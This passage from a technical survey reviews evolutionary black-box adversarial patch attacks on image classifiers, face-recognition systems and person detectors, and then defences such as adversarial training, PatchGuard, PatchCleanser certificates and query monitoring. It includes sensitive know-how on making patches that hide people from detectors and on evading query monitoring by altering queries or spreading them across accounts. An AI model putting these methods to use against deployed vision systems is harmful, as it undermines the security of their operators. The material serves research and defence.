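In an example front from NSGA-II, only some patches fool the system, and the study picks the best-blended of those. In another example, a patch near the nose lowers the similarity score between two photographs of one person from 0.89 to 0.49, and the system decides they show different people. The tests used a population of 80 and ran for up to 10,000 generations. If the search queries every child once, a full run takes about 800,000 queries for one face.

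### Camouflage from coloured circles

*CamoPatch* (Williams and Li, 2023) needs neither a weight nor a population, because it turns one goal into a condition. Its search minimises the L2 distance between the patch and the area it covers, provided that the classifier gives a wrong label. If only one of two candidates fools the classifier, the search keeps that one, and if both do, it keeps the one closer to the original. By this rule, B would beat A in the example above, and both would beat C and D.

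CamoPatch uses the same encoding as Art-Attack, the pair's earlier attack on whole images. It draws 100 semi-transparent circles on a black square of 40 by 40 pixels, which covers 3.2% of the image. Each circle takes seven numbers, so the search sets 700 numbers instead of the patch's 4,800 colour values. CamoPatch uses the distance measure to pull the circles toward the colours underneath, instead of clipping the result as Art-Attack does.

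In four rounds out of five, a (1+1) evolution strategy changes the circles. In the fifth, the search tries a random new position and decides by simulated annealing whether to move there. It accepts a worse position with probability

exp(−d / T), where T = 300 / k.

Here d is the increase in the loss and k is the round number. A move that raises the loss by 0.15 has a 95% chance of being accepted in round 100, 61% in round 1,000 and 0.7% in round 10,000. The patch therefore moves almost freely at first and settles later. As worded, the rule also covers moves from a position where the patch works to one where it fails, so the search can lose a working position it had already found.

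Williams and Li ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, with 10,000 queries for each. The table gives the success rate and, for successful attacks, the average distance from the original image. "Shrunk Patch-RS" is a version of Patch-RS that they adapted to minimise this distance too.

| Network, 2023 | CamoPatch | Patch-RS | Shrunk Patch-RS | Texture dictionary |
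|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90.3%; 0.09 | 93.2%; 0.63 | 93.2%; 0.42 | 52.9%; 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.0%; 0.08 | 84.1%; 0.67 | 84.1%; 0.45 | 61.0%; 0.61 |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.0%; 0.09 | 81.0%; 0.71 | 81.0%; 0.68 | 61.9%; 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 94.0%; 0.15 | 88.0%; 0.74 | 88.0%; 0.41 | 65.2%; 0.92 |

CamoPatch's patches were five to eight times closer to the original image than those of ordinary Patch-RS. The adapted version of Patch-RS could not match CamoPatch because Patch-RS uses only eight colours, which can't imitate fur or grass. The plain L2 distance for a square of this size filled with random full-strength colours would be about 40, so the published distances must be on some other scale. They are useful only for comparing the attacks with each other.

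Hiding the patch seems to lower the success rate only slightly, but CamoPatch's lead over Patch-RS on ResNet-50 is doubtful. In the 2026 rerun by Gupta and colleagues, Patch-RS fooled ResNet-50 on 92.4% of images with a patch covering only 2% of each image. A larger patch should succeed more often, so Patch-RS's 84.1% here may reflect a weak run or different settings.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was easier to fool than the ordinary one, but the patches that fooled it were about twice as far from the original. Adversarial training accustoms a network to small changes, so it makes sense that a patch has to change more to succeed.

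Simulated annealing raised success by four percentage points over plain random search on the adversarially trained networks, but made almost no difference on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Using 300 circles instead of 100 gave worse results, probably because the evolution strategy could not tune 2,100 numbers with the queries available. An attack on one image took about 440 seconds, partly because the search always uses its full 10,000 queries.

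Williams (2025), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, later used evolved circles against methods that explain a classifier's decisions.

### What gradients add

L2 distance is only a rough guide to what people notice, because a slight change can stand out against a clear sky while a much larger one can disappear in foliage. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) accounts for this in a white-box attack that makes invisible patches. The attack estimates the eye's sensitivity at each pixel from how much the neighbouring pixels vary, then looks for a position that matters to the classifier but where people are unlikely to notice changes. While adjusting the patch, it changes red, green and blue by equal amounts, because people notice changes in brightness less than changes in colour.

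In targeted attacks on four ImageNet networks, with "toaster" as the target class, IAP succeeded on 99.1% to 99.6% of images. Dutta and Zhang also showed 28 people pairs of clean and altered images and asked which image, if any, was adversarial. The participants correctly identified 4.2% of the IAP images and 94.5% of those with patches made by projected gradient descent, limited to 16 brightness steps. All the participants had a background in machine learning, so ordinary viewers would probably notice even less.

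These results are much stronger than CamoPatch's, which were for untargeted attacks. But an IAP patch covers 14% of the image, over four times as much as a CamoPatch square, and a larger patch can spread the change more thinly. Dutta and Zhang found that larger patches were more effective and harder to see. A patch this large and faint is more like an ordinary perturbation confined to one region than like a sticker.

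A black-box version uses a surrogate model to choose the patch's position and natural evolution strategies to estimate gradients. With 12,000 queries, it succeeded in 89% to 97% of untargeted attacks on five networks. Its score on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference where lower is better, was 0.27 on VGG13, compared with 0.23 for the white-box attack on VGG16. In untargeted attacks, the patch therefore seems to be only slightly more visible without access to the gradients. These tests don't show whether the black-box version could also force a chosen label.

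### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

A patch on clothing can look like something people expect to see there, even though it can't match a background that keeps changing. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) searched for such patches with an image generator called BigGAN, which turns a list of 120 numbers, its latent vector, into a 128-by-128-pixel picture. Because BigGAN was trained on photographs, most vectors of moderate magnitude produce a picture that looks like a photograph.

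The search uses a natural evolution strategy, but it adds its random samples to the latent vector instead of the pixels. For each sample, the generator draws a patch, the program pastes it onto photographs of people, and an object detector returns its confidence that a person is present. The search then moves the vector in the direction that lowers this confidence. The fitness also includes terms that reward smoothness and resemblance to a chosen class of object. The program limits each latent value to between −10 and 10, since extreme values produce abstract shapes.

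The result is one patch for all photographs. The table gives the detector's average precision for the class "person", a measure that combines how many people it finds with how many of its detections are correct. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Detector, 2023 | No attack | Evolution strategy on pixels | Evolution strategy on generator | White-box, natural | White-box, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
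| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0% | 77.7% | 23.2% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0% | 77.9% | 16.3% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0% | 71.8% | 28.6% | 36.1% | 25.6% |
| SSD | 72.4% | 67.2% | 37.2% | 35.9% | 43.7% |
| DETR (a transformer) | 95.4% | 87.7% | 57.3% | 86.6% | 85.9% |

Restricting the patch to natural pictures greatly helped the black-box search. The same kind of search barely worked when it had to set 49,152 colour values, but did well with 120 numbers. The restriction also made the attack weaker than the unrestricted white-box attack on all three YOLO detectors. The weak white-box results on DETR are probably due to poor settings, since an attacker with gradients should be able to do at least as well as one without them.

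Doubling the weight on resemblance to an object shows more clearly how that resemblance affects the attack. It raised the best average precision on every detector by 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points, which means the attack became weaker. Lapid and colleagues write in their discussion that a higher weight improves the attack, but their main results show the opposite.

Each black-box attack has a budget of 110,000 queries, from a population of 110 over 1,000 rounds. This figure appears to count patches rather than images. The search tests each patch on several photographs, so the number of queries in the usual sense, one per image, must be higher.

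Forty people rated how natural the patches looked on a scale from 0 to 100%. The evolved patches averaged 72%, compared with 60% for the natural white-box patches and about 14% for the unrestricted ones. Each average covers only three patches, and one of the white-box patches received a perfect score, so the evolved patches' lead over the natural white-box ones is uncertain. The ratings also measure only how much a patch looks like a real picture, so a patch could score well and still seem odd on a person wearing it.

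### Why printing can undo a patch

All of these experiments changed the image file directly, but a printed patch reaches the classifier through a printer and a camera. The printer can't reproduce every colour, and the light in the room shifts the colours it does print. An angled view squeezes the pattern, and distance blurs it. Suppose the camera records a two-by-two block of the patch as four pixels with the values 1, 0, 0 and 1. From twice as far away, it records the block as one pixel of about 0.5, which removes the contrast that the search found.

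The usual remedy is to score each patch by its average fitness over random transformations:

F(patch) = (1/K) · Σ F(tₛ(patch)),

where each tₛ is a random combination of changes in size, angle, brightness and so on. Brown and colleagues already did this for their printed toaster patch in 2017, but they had gradients. In a black-box attack, every transformed copy is another query. With K = 10, a limit of 10,000 queries allows the search to test only 1,000 patches.

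Averaging over randomly sampled transformations also makes the fitness noisy. If a patch happens to be tested on ten easy transformations, its score is too high, and better patches may fail to replace it. The search can test all candidates on the same ten transformations, which risks fitting the patch to those ten, or it can sample more transformations, which takes more queries.

Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, used NSGA-II to evolve patches that hide vehicles from detectors using both a visible-light and an infrared camera. They optimized the patches for attack strength, resemblance to the surroundings and small area. A population of 60 over 80 generations gives 4,800 candidates. Testing each one at three placements in five scenes takes 72,000 queries, each with a pair of images.

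On one dataset of drone photographs, the patches succeeded 64% to 82% of the time, depending on the detector. In simulated snow, desert and city night scenes, the rates were 54% to 59%. Huang and colleagues did not build physical patches, so even the lower rates come from computer tests. They say they chose "the candidate with the highest fitness" at the end, but three separate goals don't define a single highest fitness, so they must have used some further rule to choose.

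Averaging over transformations adds fewer queries if the search does it sparingly. PATCH-BANDIT, the attack on object detectors in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, needed a median of 1,079 queries on YOLOv5 without averaging and 1,582 with it. The paper's headline median of 49 queries seems to be a number of rounds, since 49 rounds of 22 queries, plus one query, make exactly 1,079. The median with averaging fits 51 rounds of 31 queries, plus one. The attack therefore probably tests the transformations once per round, not for every candidate. Success on the plain image hardly changed, at 79.3% with averaging and 77.5% without.

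### Results outside the computer

*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive physical test of an evolved patch that year. It uses differential evolution to design a single patch that stops models of infrared images from recognising a person. The attacker can't see the model's weights or gradients but can see its internal representation of each image, which an ordinary black-box attacker can't.

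The patch is a grid of five by five cells with curved edges. According to the paper, 85 numbers define it, of which 25 switch the cells on or off and 60 bend the edges. Hu and colleagues chose thick, smooth lines because a search over separate pixels tends to find fine patterns that disappear when the patch is made and filmed. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) made a similar choice in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, using a greedy search to build a symmetric patch from soft blobs.

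| Test of the infrared patch, 2026 | Distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, 300 images | not applicable | 94.3% |
| Indoor video | 6.2–11.0 m | 70.8% |
| Outdoor video | 7.8–12.6 m | 74.0% |

The patch's success rate was 20 to 24 percentage points lower in the physical test than in the digital one, but the patch still worked in most frames. The researchers sampled three frames per second from videos of 80 to 90 seconds, or roughly 250 frames per scene. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so they provide less evidence than 250 independent images would, and the small difference between indoors and outdoors could easily be chance. The physical test also appears to use the model that was easiest to fool digitally. On three other models, the digital success rate was only 34% to 62%.

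PATCH-BANDIT's physical test was much smaller, with four photographs of bottles. Without a patch, YOLOv5 recognised the bottles with more than 90% confidence. With a printed patch on the original bottle, it labelled the bottle "chair" from the front and "tvmonitor" at a slight angle. On two other bottles, it still detected "bottle", with 41% and 81% confidence, but drew the box in the wrong place. The attack failed on both of these bottles by the paper's standard for digital attacks, which requires confidence in the original class to fall to 10% or less.

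White-box patches also succeed less often when printed. Dutta and Zhang printed IAP patches without adapting them for printing and measured an average success rate of 70% across several objects and viewpoints, compared with more than 99% in their digital ImageNet tests.

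## Defences and how they fare against these attacks

Almost none of the networks attacked so far had a defence. A defence can hide the gradient, make the fitness noisy, reduce the effect of each change, remove a patch before classification, or stop the attacker from sending enough queries. How well it works depends on whether the attack needs what the defence takes away.

### Defences that hide the gradient

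Some defences process each image before the network classifies it. Bit-depth reduction rounds colour values to fewer levels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Rounding leaves gradient attacks with no slope to follow, because its gradient is zero except at the jumps between levels, where it is undefined.

A defence that removes three of the eight bits in each colour value leaves 32 levels about 0.03 apart. When ZOO changes a single value slightly, the value usually rounds to the same level as before, so the probabilities stay the same. GenAttack changes many values at once, by up to 0.02 each early on, and roughly a third of them round to a different level. The candidates therefore still get different probabilities, so GenAttack can still select among them.

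Alzantot and colleagues tested this in 2018 with targeted attacks. The third defence in the table, total variance minimisation, is random.

| Defence | Dataset | L-infinity limit | GenAttack's success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| Bit-depth reduction | ImageNet | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
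| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |
| Total variance minimisation | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 |

On ImageNet, ZOO succeeded on 8% of images against bit-depth reduction and on none against JPEG compression. Bit-depth reduction raised GenAttack's median query count by about half, from 11,081. GenAttack's JPEG results are weaker evidence that it can overcome the defence, because it could change each value three times as much as in the undefended tests and still needed twice as many queries. Within the usual limit of 0.05, JPEG compression might have stopped many more attacks.

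White-box attackers can get around these defences too. They apply the rounding when they classify the image but leave it out when they calculate the gradient. Alzantot and colleagues cite a 2018 review that found that seven of nine defences from that year's ICLR conference relied on missing or misleading gradients.

### Defences that make the fitness noisy

Total variance minimisation drops half of the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. The classifier therefore gives the same image different probabilities each time, so a poor candidate can outrank a good one by luck, and GenAttack may keep the poor one for the next generation.

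To counter the randomness, Alzantot and colleagues queried the classifier 32 times for each candidate and averaged the fitness values, which reduces their random spread by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier returned the target label three times in a row.

The median attack tested 5,888 candidates and used 188,416 queries, compared with 804 queries on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. At Google Cloud's 2025 price, this would cost about $283 per image. Randomness therefore made the attack far more expensive, even though the attacker again had three times the usual limit.

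The defence is slow, and it cut the network's accuracy on clean images from 80% to 40%. Retraining on reconstructed images can recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in an image, rather than hiding that sensitivity. Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial images made on other networks to the training set. It was the most effective defence against transfer attacks in a 2017 competition, but that result may not carry over to query attacks, which fit the perturbation to the defended network itself.

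In 2018, GenAttack succeeded on 95% of images against an Inception-v3 network trained this way, with a median of 21,966 queries, up from 11,081 without this training. The extra queries add about $16 per image at Google Cloud's 2025 price. The basic version of the attack succeeded on 93% of images, and its median rose from 97,493 queries to 163,995.

The stronger form of adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues introduced, repeatedly attacks the network during training. Recent tests suggest that it still works well against faint query attacks. *NERO-Net*, a 2026 study discussed below, tested two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, a standard test that runs several white-box attacks followed by Square Attack. With a limit of 8 brightness steps, the networks still correctly classified 40% to 47% of the images they had classified correctly before the attacks. For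 the evolved network, the last two attacks, including Square Attack, together lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Square Attack therefore found almost nothing that the gradient attacks had missed, although this doesn't show how well it would have done alone.

The same kind of training offers little protection against patches. In 2026, Gupta and colleagues ran STROKE on two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, one trained against L2 changes of up to 3 and the other against L-infinity changes of up to 4 brightness steps. At a nominal patch area of 2%, STROKE fooled both networks on every image, needing a mean of 381 queries for the first and 243 for the second, compared with 796 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

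### Why resistance to faint changes doesn't cover patches

The clearest example is *PatchAttack* (2020), in which Yang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-152 that combined adversarial training with feature denoising, which smooths the network's internal feature maps to remove the noise that small perturbations cause. The defence worked as intended against projected gradient descent, which lowered accuracy only from 61.6% to 45.5% after 100 steps with full access to the weights.

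Plain coloured rectangles lowered the network's accuracy to 0% while covering an average of 0.48% of the image, about the area of a square 16 pixels wide. The table compares this network with an undefended ResNet-50. Each cell gives the remaining accuracy or the targeted success rate, followed by the patch area and the mean number of queries.

| Attack, 2020 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 with feature denoising |
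|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, coloured rectangles | 0.0%; 5.41%; 9,681 | 0.0%; 0.48%; 9,287 |
| Untargeted, textured squares of 4% | 0.3%; 5.06%; 1,137 | 1.6%; 4.71%; 919 |
| Targeted, coloured rectangles | 25.9%; 18.45%; 28,361 | 38.3%; 6.39%; 27,464 |
| Targeted, textured squares of 4% | 99.7%; 9.97%; 8,643 | 94.6%; 13.40%; 13,932 |

In untargeted attacks, the defended network was easier to fool with a tiny plain patch than the undefended one. In the targeted attacks in the last row, it was harder to fool, and textured squares needed about a third more area and 61% more queries to produce the chosen label. The textures came from an ordinary VGG19, and an adversarially trained network may respond to different patterns. The two networks also differ in depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence.

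A linear model shows how a network can resist faint changes and still be vulnerable to patches. Let W be the sum of the absolute sizes of all its weights. If the attacker can change every value by up to ε, the output moves by at most

ε · W.

A patch reaches only the weights in its own region. If these make up a share s of W, and the patch can move each value by about 0.5 in the harmful direction, the output moves by

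0.5 · s · W.

The patch is the stronger attack whenever s is greater than 2ε. With ε at 4 brightness steps, or 0.016, the patch needs to cover a region that holds just over 3% of the total weight. That region is about 3% of the image if the weights are spread evenly, but it could be much smaller if the network relies heavily on one spot.

Adversarial training can make W smaller, but it doesn't stop the network from concentrating its weights in a few places. The training images never have a region replaced, so the network isn't penalised for depending on a single region. CutMix does replace regions, which may be why it helped against textured patches, whereas training on stylized images hardly did.

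### Evolving a more resistant network

Defenders can also use evolutionary algorithms. Dong and colleagues sort such defences by whether they evolve the training data, the network's design, the training method, or the safeguards around a deployed system. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) evolved the network's design, hoping to find networks that resist attacks without adversarial training.

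Each candidate is a list of layers, their settings and the connections between them. In every generation, the search makes four altered copies of the best network, trains each for 10 to 30 minutes, and measures two accuracies. C is the accuracy on clean images, and A is the share of correctly classified images that survive the one-step fast gradient sign method. The fitness is

F = 17 · C · A / (C + 16 · A).

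The best network had a clean accuracy (C) of 0.875, an accuracy on attacked images (A) of 0.333 and a fitness of 0.798. Fitness depends more on clean accuracy, since raising C by 0.10 would add about 0.08, while the same increase in A would add about 0.03. However, a network that fails on every attacked image still gets a fitness of 0.

Valentim and colleagues deliberately chose a weak attack, because a stronger one would have reduced A to almost zero for every candidate, leaving no useful differences for the search to select on.

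Evolution made the network more resistant to the one-step attack used in the fitness function, but left it with hardly any resistance to a stronger attack. After longer ordinary training, the evolved network kept 47.9% of its correct answers under the one-step attack, but only 0.13% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

Adversarial training helped, but the evolved network still did worse than the design the search started from. After AutoAttack, it classified 34.0% of all images correctly, compared with about 40% for the starting design. The 40% in the paper's abstract is for the evolved network and excludes images it misclassified before the attack. Valentim and colleagues suggest that their network, which has eight times as many parameters as the starting design, needed different training settings.

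The evolved network kept 71.0% of its correct answers under an L2 limit of 0.5, compared with 60.8% for the starting design. The search never tested candidates against L2 changes, so the advantage could be a real benefit of the design or a lucky side effect.

### Smoothing the patch or limiting its reach

Defences against patches can use the fact that the attacker changes only one region. Local gradient smoothing looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and smooths them before classification. ("Gradient" here means the change between pixels, not the gradient of the loss.) Many white-box patches are full of these sharp contrasts.

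In the 2020 tests of textured squares, this defence lowered targeted success only from 99.7% to 97.5%, although the average patch area rose from 9.97% to 13.25%. The textures imitate real photographs, so a filter that removed all of them would also remove much of the fur and grass in ordinary images. A query attack also adapts to the filter automatically, because each score already includes the filter's effect and the search favours textures that survive it.

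PatchGuard, published in 2021, limits how much of the network a patch can affect. It uses a network such as BagNet, which adds up evidence from small squares of the image. If the squares are 17 pixels wide and start at every eighth pixel, a 224 by 224 image has 676 of them, and a patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 36, or about 5%. PatchGuard looks for a region with suspiciously strong evidence for one class and leaves that evidence out of the total.

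PatchGuard's guarantee assumes a single patch, whereas STROKE scatters many small pieces. In 2026, STROKE fooled a BagNet defended by PatchGuard on 55.2% of images, with a mean of 4,817 queries. That mean counts each failed attack as 10,000 queries, so the successful ones must have averaged about 610. PatchGuard seems to protect some images well and barely slow the attack on others.

Small squares also make the network less accurate. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that PatchGuard classified 54.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended vision transformer.

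### PatchCleanser: a certificate step by step

PatchCleanser works with any classifier. It covers parts of the image with blank masks, and for some images it can prove that no patch of a given size will change its answer. This proof, called a certificate, holds even against an attacker who has the classifier's weights and can make unlimited queries.

The masks must be large enough that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions in each direction, the spacing s and the mask width m are

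s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1.

A patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 image is 32 pixels wide. Six mask positions in each direction give 36 masks, spaced 33 pixels apart. Each mask is 64 pixels wide and covers about 8% of the image.

To classify an image, the defence takes these steps:

1. Apply each mask separately and record the 36 answers. If they all agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority answer, keep it in place, and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all the answers still match the minority answer, return it.
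3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

To certify a clean photograph, the defender applies each mask on its own and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. The photograph is certified if the classifier gives the right label every time.

Suppose a photograph of a dog passes, and an attacker then adds a patch that mask A hides completely. With mask A in place, the image is identical to the clean photograph under the same mask, so the answer is "dog". The defence could return a wrong label in only three ways, and all of them fail:

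- **All 36 answers agree on a wrong label.** They can't, because mask A gives "dog".
- **A wrong minority answer passes the second round.** One of the second masks is A, which hides the patch and gives "dog". The answers then disagree, so the defence rejects the minority answer.
- **The defence falls back on a wrong majority.** In that case, "dog" from mask A is a minority answer. The patch is already hidden, so every second mask also gives "dog", and the defence returns it in step 2.

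Every patch within the assumed limits gets the same label, so an evolutionary search has nothing to select.

### What the certificate costs and assumes

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images in 2021, less than a percentage point below the undefended network. It certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for PatchGuard. The other 37.9% have no such guarantee, though they aren't necessarily vulnerable.

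Classification took 672 milliseconds per image. Using fewer masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but the masks had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. Most clean images need only the first 36 predictions. An attacker's images are more likely to make these predictions disagree and trigger the second round, so the provider tends to spend more computation on them.

The certificate also depends on the size, shape and number of patches. Xiang and colleagues tested some broader assumptions on 500 ImageNet images:

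| What the attacker may use, 2021 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square covering 1% | 68.2% |
| Any one rectangle covering up to 1% | 49.8% |
| One square covering 2% | 63.2% |
| Two squares covering 1% each | 45.8% |

An irregular outline does not weaken the defence as long as the patch fits inside the square the defender assumes. A long thin patch may not fit, so the defender needs masks of several shapes. For two patches, the defender must hide two places at once and check combinations of four masks instead of two.

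This approach doesn't work against an attack like STROKE, which uses about 21 strokes to cover 2% of the image. Masks for pieces 24 pixels long would each cover about 6.5% of the image, so hiding 21 widely scattered strokes could blank out almost all of it.

Larger patches also reduce certified accuracy, which fell to 20.5% for a square covering a quarter of the image. DevoPatch needed about that much area on average for a targeted attack. The guarantee no longer applies if the patch is larger than the defender assumed.

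In *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) try to estimate the patch's size from the image. Their method starts with masks covering at least a quarter of the image and shrinks them until none gives consistent answers. But it assumes the patch can fool the classifier with any one of its pixels. An attacker could make a patch that stops working when partly covered, and the method would then underestimate its size.

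### Newer masking defences

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one. It arranges the masks so that every possible patch is hidden by exactly k of them. If the classifier's predictions on the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly k times, the defence returns that class. The paper reports up to 13.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, with far fewer checks.

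The rule as worded seems to leave a gap. Suppose k is 2, so two masks hide the patch and the classifier labels those two images "dog". The patch could make it label one other masked image "dog", two "cat" and all the rest "wolf". "Dog" then appears three times and only "cat" appears exactly twice, so the defence returns "cat". A certificate has to rule out every such pattern, so the method needs a further condition to be secure.

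A certificate also requires the true label, so a provider can measure the share of certified images in a test set but can't use this procedure to tell whether a particular user's image is safe. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify images after deployment, including ones that already contain a patch. It compares its method with PatchCURE (2024), which it treats as the leading masking defence.

Masking works badly when the evidence for a class is concentrated in one place. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German road signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs. The error rate was about 3% with a mask at the border but 50% to 59% with a mask over the centre, because a central mask could hide the number on a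 speed limit sign.

They then trained the classifier on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, often including one near the centre. For ResNet-50, certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while the defended classifier's accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The network had learned to use whatever remained visible, but no training can recover a digit that a mask hides completely.

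Against actual patches, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 74.6% with PatchCleanser, slightly worse than the 76.6% it scored without it. After the new training, the defended network reached 85.7%. These patches targeted the network without its masks, so an attacker who searched against the full defence would probably do more damage, and the certificate guarantees only 60.0%.

### Watching for similar queries

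A provider can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect the attacker's search from the queries. The provider reduces each image to a fingerprint, a short code that is similar for similar images, and compares it with the fingerprints of earlier queries.

Evolutionary attacks are easy to recognise because they send many similar images. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, any two candidates for the same photograph differ by at most 0.10 in each pixel value. Two versions of a photograph with different patches, each covering 2% of the image, share at least 96% of their pixels. Even a search for one patch that works on many photographs, such as HARDBEAT's, has to send each photograph hundreds of times.

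Monitoring for similar queries works best against long targeted searches. If a service banned an account after 50 similar images, GenAttack's median targeted attack on Inception-v3 would need 222 accounts, and an average targeted attack with DevoPatch would need 26. But Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 with a median of 11 queries in untargeted tests, so it would usually finish before the ban. A strict transfer attack sends the service no search queries to detect.

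A lower threshold catches shorter attacks but bans more innocent users. The provider also has to store and compare fingerprints for all its traffic, and to link related accounts.

Attackers can also crop, shift or recolour each query to change its fingerprint. This also changes the scores, so the search may need extra queries to average out the noise. Even so, adaptive attackers have made this kind of monitoring less effective.
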